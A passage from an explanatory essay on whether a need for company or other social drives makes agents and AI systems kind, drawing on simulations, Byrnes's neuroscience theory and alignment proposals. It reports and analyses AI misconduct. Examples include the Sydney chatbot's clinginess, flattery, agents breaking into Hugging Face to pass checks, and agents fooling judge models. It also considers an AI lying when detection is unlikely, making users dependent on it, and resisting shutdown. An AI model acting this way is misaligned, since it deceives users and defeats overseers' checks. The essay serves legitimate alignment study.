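The possessor with a need for contact has a strong reason to keep its only partner near and alive, but no reason to feed it before it is in danger of dying. So it should wait until the partner has been hungry for nine steps. A fed partner stays High for ten steps on average, so it would be hungry for about nine steps in every 19, or 47 percent of the time. A coupled possessor would feed it at the first sign of hunger, leaving it hungry for about one step in 11, or 9 percent of the time.

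A partner that can leave should get better treatment. If it would walk away after three hungry steps, the possessor has to feed it sooner. But if locking the door takes less from the possessor than giving up a meal, it can lock the door and again wait until the ninth step to share. Albarracin and colleagues found that a partner's ability to respond matters in their game too. Against a partner that copied the agent's last move, looking two rounds ahead instead of one raised an agent's cooperation from 47 to 95 percent. That agent gave its partner's points some weight, but the increase came from looking further ahead.

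One objection is that a hungry companion may be worse company. We can model this by letting a Low partner satisfy only part of the need for company, so that its hunger adds 1.47 to the possessor's drive. Passing food is then worth 1.47, as with the coupling term, and the possessor feeds its partner promptly. But passing food keeps this value only while the possessor needs that partner's company, and the value falls to zero again if it finds another companion.

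Albarracin and colleagues suggest building agents with a social need that depends on their partners' welfare. Such an agent might well be helpful, but much of its helpfulness would come from that built-in link. The same is true of an earlier simulation by Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*. Their agents had a need for affiliation, and they gave food to others and healed them when they were hurt because the designers had made helping satisfy that need. Attacking a friend sharply reduced an agent's sense of affiliation, while attacking an enemy reduced it little or not at all.

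### Small worlds and similar partners

The simulated worlds are very simple. In the basic task, the possessor has two actions and one partner, which cannot refuse, deceive or repay it. No agent has to decide which of several hungry partners to feed, or whether help might do harm. The experiments can show that coupling is enough to produce sharing under these conditions, but they are weak evidence about what people or animals need to be kind.

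Yoshida and Man also added the coupling by hand. In their 2024 paper, they call the coupling term "hypothetical" and take their results to mean that helping needs some motive beyond an agent's regulation of its own body. They do not explain how an animal would acquire that motive. Parental care and shared childhood experience are possible sources, but the simulation includes neither.

*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) argues that artificial agents must be vulnerable themselves to have full empathy. Antonio Damasio, a coauthor, says in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that such an agent must also behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Yoshida and Man's results support the second requirement more than the first. All the agents that possessed food were vulnerable to hunger, but only those also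 affected by their partner's hunger learned to share.

Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) propose that vulnerability could lead to care over a long enough time. They argue that an agent that depends on others to survive has reason to keep them able to act, and may come to treat them as part of itself. The reason to keep others able to act resembles the instrumental link, with survival in place of company, and it does not extend to someone who will never be useful to the agent. Treating others as part of itself would supply the missing coupling, but Yoshida and Man's experiments do not test whether agents come to do this, since their agents either had the coupling from the start or never acquired it.

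Finally, both agents have the same set point, and the decoder works because they express hunger in the same way. If a starving partner showed the expression the possessor shows when full, the possessor would leave it to starve. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) examines a related problem in agents that learn what is rewarding for themselves and use that knowledge to judge how well others are doing. This works when everyone wants the same things, but an agent still judges by its own preferences when others want something different, as a sociable host does when he keeps inviting a tired guest to stay longer.

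## What an AI without a social need would lack

The simulated agents that fed their hungry partners had no need for company, but a programmer had given them a coupling term. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that evolution gave people something comparable, for reasons particular to human history. They think an AI would not become kind unless its developers found a way to make it kind.

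### Kindness as a product of human history

Our ancestors raised helpless children, lived in small groups and dealt with the same people for years, so those who cooperated tended to leave more descendants. Evolution could in principle have produced people who cared about nobody and cooperated only when they calculated that they would benefit. Real affection for relatives and friends was an easier way to get much the same behaviour, because such calculations are hard to get right and other people may notice that someone is making them. Developers train an AI by different methods, so it could learn to cooperate when that is useful without coming to care about anyone.

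Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) makes a similar point by comparing an AI with an intelligent alien. The alien would have evolved, so it would probably have motives connected with food, injury or offspring. If its species were social, it might also feel loyalty to its group and resent those who took more than their share. An AI might have none of these motives. As the example of resentment shows, social evolution produces more than kindness.

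Kindness may be less of an accident than this argument suggests. Some members of the crow family console each other, as some mammals do, although birds and mammals are only distantly related. But all these animals evolved and have young that depend on care, so they do not show that a mind with a very different origin would become kind.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, gives a more specific reason to expect an uncaring AI. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such an AI might run a company for years or found a new science, which it could not do by acting at random. Byrnes sees only two realistic explanations for how it would find actions that work. It could imitate people who already know what to do, or it could search for whatever actions achieve its goal.

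An AI that searches for ways to reach a goal tends to ignore whatever the goal leaves out. If the goal is for people to be happy, the AI might drug them. If the goal is to avoid lying, it might learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes thinks people also search this way, but that their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless about it.

Soares and Yudkowsky's argument depends little on the need for company. They expect an AI to lack concern for others, and they could be right even if loneliness had never made anyone kind. If the need for company did help concern to develop in humans, it was one of several conditions that did. Giving an AI that need would not supply the others, such as parental care or a childhood among equals.

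### How Byrnes thinks social drives work

Byrnes has also proposed a detailed theory of where human concern comes from. He divides the brain into two systems. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, learns about the world from experience. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives, which produce the reward signals that determine what a person comes to want. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls this a "remarkable synthesis" and expects research on the Steering Subsystem to help make AI safe.

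*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defines a desire as something a person has learned to want because thinking of it came just before a reward. For example, people aren't born wanting world peace but can learn to want it. Desires fade if they stop predicting reward. This is a problem for the developmental link, because if a child learns to care about a friend only because the friend relieves loneliness, the concern should fade once the friend no longer does so, unless another drive keeps rewarding it.

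That drive would have to respond to how the friend is doing, which is hard to arrange. A person learns who their friends are and what losing a job means, so genes cannot specify in advance which brain activity means "my friend has lost her job". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a solution that starts with inborn detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people. These detectors switch on a signal that the brain is thinking about another person. Other cells learn to predict that signal, so just thinking about an absent friend can set it off, much as hearing about a spider behind you can make you nervous.

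Attention helps the brain learn the right associations. If someone is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears, the brainstem pulls their attention to the spider, so they learn to fear spiders and not the singer. Byrnes proposes that something similar happens with feelings. When the signal for another person comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is then likely to be the other person's, and the hypothalamus can respond to it as such.

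Byrnes calls the circuit that does this the "compassion / spite circuit". Its effect depends on whether the brain sees the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

| Your view of the other person | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
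| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

The strength of the reward also depends on arousal, the bodily alertness that people feel around someone important to them. A simplified formula for the theory would be:

reward = s × a × f

The reward is s × a × f, where s is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, a is arousal, and f is how good or bad the other person seems to feel. If a friend is distressed, so that f is −3, and arousal is 2, the reward is −6, which is unpleasant. The same distress in an enemy gives +6. If arousal is only 0.1, the friend's distress gives −0.3 and hardly matters.

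Unlike the formula for the drive for company, this one includes the other person's feelings and leaves out how long you have been alone. Byrnes assigns loneliness to a separate circuit, citing the 2025 mouse study by Liu and colleagues. He also proposes a "drive to think about or interact with other people". His theory is therefore a version of the separate drives hypothesis.

In Byrnes's account, sympathy makes people care about others, and the drive to think about people could still help by keeping their attention on others. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to see, and one way to stop the unpleasantness is to look away. Byrnes suggests that an interest in others may be part of the reason people don't always do this. Love, anxiety and the wish to be seen as compassionate may also contribute.

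### Approval when nobody is watching

The wish for approval could explain some decent behavior that the need for company does not. *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes that people get a small reward from imagining that someone they admire would approve of them. Byrnes suggests that many people imagine this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that the reward is the source of pride. It also gives them a reason to behave well in private. Someone who is certain that nobody will find out about a misdeed may still feel uneasy, as they might while sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside.

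This could be why students in the experiments by Maner and colleagues paid a stranger properly even when they did not expect to meet the stranger. They may have been thinking about how someone else would judge them. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because an experimenter cannot easily remove an imagined audience.

Much of the theory is still hypothesis. Byrnes is very confident about the division into two subsystems, but calls the proposed social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the cells that would class a person as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes guesses that the signal for another person comes from the medial preoptic area, where Liu and colleagues found the isolation neurons. A 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still describes the answer as a sketch. When a reader suggested psychological experiments to test the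 theory, Byrnes replied that almost any result would be easy to explain. That may be a fair criticism of the experiments, but it also means the theory does not yet rule out much.

Psychopathy offers a partial test of the theory. Byrnes proposes that callous people have unusually low arousal, which would weaken both sympathy and the wish for approval but leave drives such as hunger intact. If loneliness, like hunger, does not depend on arousal, callous people should still need company, and surveys do find that many are lonely. They should also care less about approval, but Foulkes and colleagues found that more manipulative people worked relatively faster for a Facebook "Like" than for money. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because manipulative people in an ordinary sample may not have low arousal.

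### Motives that would be missing

An AI with no social need would not want people around for their company. It might still depend on them to run its data centres or pay for its electricity, but that dependence would end once machines could do the work. By contrast, a person rich enough to need nobody's help usually still wants friends.

An AI without a social need would also lose less by being shunned. Exclusion can hurt people both because they miss the company and because they know others think badly of them. In Byrnes's theory, different circuits produce these two effects. An AI that could not feel lonely could therefore still dislike disapproval, if its developers had given it something like the wish for approval.

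Without either motive, an AI would be under less pressure to remain acceptable to others. But that pressure is a weak safeguard for a very capable AI. Suppose a lie gains the liar 1 unit, and discovery would lead to exclusion, a loss of 20 units. On average, the liar benefits if the chance of discovery is below 5 percent. Most people cannot be that sure they will avoid discovery, but an AI that was much better than people at deception might be. It could need company as badly as anyone and still lie, because the lie would not put its company at risk.

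Pride in being honest can deter a lie even when discovery is impossible. If every lie takes away 2 units of self-respect, a lie that gains 1 unit of something else is not worth telling. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), an imaginary pessimist and optimist argue about whether human honesty works this way. The pessimist points out that Byrnes imagines getting caught when he is tempted to lie. The optimist replies that people can also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, whose approval they could never win by deceit. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive a large imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions.

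An AI without a social need would also avoid some of the harmful effects of loneliness, such as the suspicion lonely people feel toward others and the aggression of isolated male mice. It could sit idle for a month without becoming suspicious of its next user. It would not cling out of loneliness to a user who wanted to leave, and it would have one less reason to resist being switched off.

### Whether adding the need would help

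A drive for contact would give an AI a reason to keep people nearby, but not to treat them well. The AI might accept a substitute, as mice partly did with a cloth tunnel, and talk to simulated people or copies of itself. If its developers made sure that only contact with real people satisfied the drive, it could still get that contact by making people dependent on it or preventing them from leaving.

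Even choosing a set point would be difficult. The drive in the running example, D = (4 − c)², has a set point of four hours a day, but a chatbot may talk to many people at once. If it has already had 1,000 hours of conversation in a day, one more hour raises its drive from 996² to 997². That gives a reward of −1,993β, so the chatbot would do better to turn users away.

The developers could raise the set point to 1,000 hours. If half the users then left, the chatbot would have 500 hours, and the next hour would be worth β(500² − 499²), or 999β. That would give it a strong incentive to win people back, even if they were better off without it. A flatter drive would make the numbers less extreme, but it would still push the chatbot toward too much or too little contact whenever the number of users changed.

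Developers could give an AI a social need that is met only by the company of people who are free to leave and doing well. But most of the benefit would then come from requiring that people be doing well, and a term coupling the AI's own state to people's welfare could provide that benefit without giving the AI a reason to hold on to them.

The case for giving an AI an interest in people is better than the case for giving it a social need. An AI that found suffering unpleasant might learn not to notice it, and an interest in people could keep it paying attention. But that interest would not have to grow when the AI was alone, or make solitude unpleasant. It would be closer to the drive to think about people that Byrnes describes than to loneliness.

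### Building in sympathy and approval

Byrnes sees no use for loneliness in making AI safe. In his July 2026 notes, he supposes that someone has built an AI that learns as he thinks the brain does, and that this AI is ruthless by default. He then asks what reward function its programmers should write. He would start with sympathy and approval, and leave out schadenfreude and the urge to provoke enemies.

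Sympathy alone would be dangerous. An AI that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible might strap them to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes expects the wish for approval to counter this, because it can lead to respect for what people want and pride in following norms. But an AI that wants approval may also flatter people, and a powerful enough one could brainwash them into admiring it.

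The two drives would therefore have to be balanced, and Byrnes does not know what the right balance is. The AI would also need to apply them to the right beings. People have felt too little for slaves and too much for teddy bears, and an AI could make similar mistakes on a larger scale. Byrnes would use existing methods for recognising faces and speech to help the AI identify people, but these methods could also respond to a picture of a face, which has no welfare to protect.

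Leaving out unpleasant emotions may also make an AI worse at understanding people. In Byrnes's theory, people recognise a feeling in someone else partly by briefly simulating it. *Social drives 2* therefore considers whether an AI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training, to understand spiteful people. Similarly, an AI that had never been lonely might be slow to recognise loneliness in a user. If so, the best reason to give an AI some capacity for loneliness would be to help it understand people, and a brief simulation might be enough for that, without a lasting drive to find company.

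Byrnes currently favors a plan to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that takes pride in finding the truth and telling people, even when they would rather not hear it. One way to produce this pride is to make the AI want the approval of honest people, but it might then learn only to seem honest, which is easier. Byrnes would rather start by making the AI dislike being confused. He thinks that people who enjoy understanding things come to admire others who explain them clearly, and then take pride in explaining things clearly themselves.

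He describes this process as convoluted and is unsure how it works. He expects the plan to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse. The plan is most useful as a set of problems that anyone copying human social drives would have to solve.

### A maternal instinct

In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct. He argued that a baby and its mother are the best example of a less intelligent being influencing a more intelligent one. The evidence from animals supports this proposal better than it supports giving AI a need for company, because parental care responds to how the young are doing.

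*What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI?* also presents parenthood as evidence that a stronger party can put a weaker one first. Its author, a father, says he would usually choose his children's interests over his own. But he acknowledges that parenthood doesn't reliably have this effect, since many parents neglect or abuse their children. Society can survive some bad parents because there are many other parents and the authorities can step in. Neither safeguard would help if a single AI became more powerful than everyone else.

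Computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to Hinton's framing and called for AI that protects people's dignity and agency. A good parent overrules a toddler who wants to play in the road, but adults do not want an AI to manage their lives that way. Parents also normally hand over control as their children grow up, while an AI that became more capable every year might become less and less likely to do so.

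The proposal also doesn't explain how to build the instinct. Mammals evolved brains that respond to the cries and smells of their young, yet a mouse that has never had a litter may ignore or attack pups. Developers would have to find a signal that reliably tracked people's welfare and that the AI could not satisfy in some other way. Byrnes's sympathy drive has the same problem.

### Kindness learned from human text

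Language models suggest that an AI can behave kindly without any of these drives. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and developers then use its predictions as its replies. People have written many examples of comforting a friend or apologising for a mistake, so a model can learn to produce such replies without needing friends itself. Byrnes accepts this. He thinks models that learn by imitation are not ruthless by default, because most of the people they imitate are not ruthless.

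But people also write about jealousy and spite. *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (Byrnes, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, tried in 2023 to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Sydney behaved like a clingy lover, though its developers had not given it a need for company. So an AI without a social need may still show the behaviour that goes with one.

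Later stages of training can also change how a model behaves. Byrnes associates each method with a typical kind of failure.

| What the training rewards | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Any human vice | Sydney's jealousy |
| Approval from people | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check | Doing whatever it takes to pass | OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 |
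| Approval from another language model | Fooling the judge | Agents that make failed work look successful |

The second row resembles the instrumental link. A model trained to win approval may be pleasant to people because pleasantness earned approval in training, and it can fail to really help them when the truth is unwelcome. The table is a rough guide, since developers use several of these methods on the same model and many other things affect its behaviour.

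Kind conduct learned from text can also be fragile. In a study of "emergent misalignment", researchers trained a model on examples of insecure computer code, and it began to show a wide range of human vices in unrelated conversations. A person with settled concern for others would be unlikely to turn cruel after learning to write insecure code. However, the result shows only that further training can undo a model's good conduct. Ordinary training might preserve it.

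To test whether a model is concerned when it comforts a user, researchers could suppress the internal activity that follows the user's sadness and check whether the model stops trying to help but can still say that the user is sad. That result would be better evidence of concern than the activity alone, because a model has to track sadness in some form just to predict what a sad character will do next, and it could do so without concern. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents could observe their partner's hunger and still let the partner starve.

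*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI can be safe without human concepts or drives, as long as its motives produce safe behaviour in every situation it actually meets where it could do serious harm. On this view, an AI might refuse to deceive people because it has learned a firm rule against deception, whether or not it cares about them. The essay concedes that this leaves some familiar worries unanswered, such as the possibility that an AI will obey the letter of its rules while finding another way to its goal.

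Byrnes doubts that kindness learned by imitation will last. He argues that imitation alone cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, so developers will rely more on training that rewards results. To explain the danger, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make discoveries there, they would have to choose which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks they could do this reliably only by judging ideas by their results. Over time, what they learned that way would replace what they had learned from people.

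If each round of new learning preserved 99 percent of the influence of human text, about 37 percent would remain after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500. This assumes that nothing renews the influence. But if the models valued kindness, they might choose to keep it, just as people pass on moral ideas much older than themselves.

One reader of Byrnes's argument raised a similar objection. People also learn from results, and their social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless, so a model that began with humanlike goals might keep them as it became more capable. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating what a person knows at a given time, but not how that person changes while learning something new. Even if he is right, developers could keep training a model to be kind while also training it to get results.

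Researchers could test this by training one model for results over a long period and regularly giving it chances to help someone when helping would lower its own score and nothing suggested that anyone would notice. If it helped less often over time, even though it could still describe the kind thing to do, Byrnes's worry would be justified. They could then repeat the training with a reward for the other person's welfare, and separately with a reward for contact, to see whether either kept the model helping.
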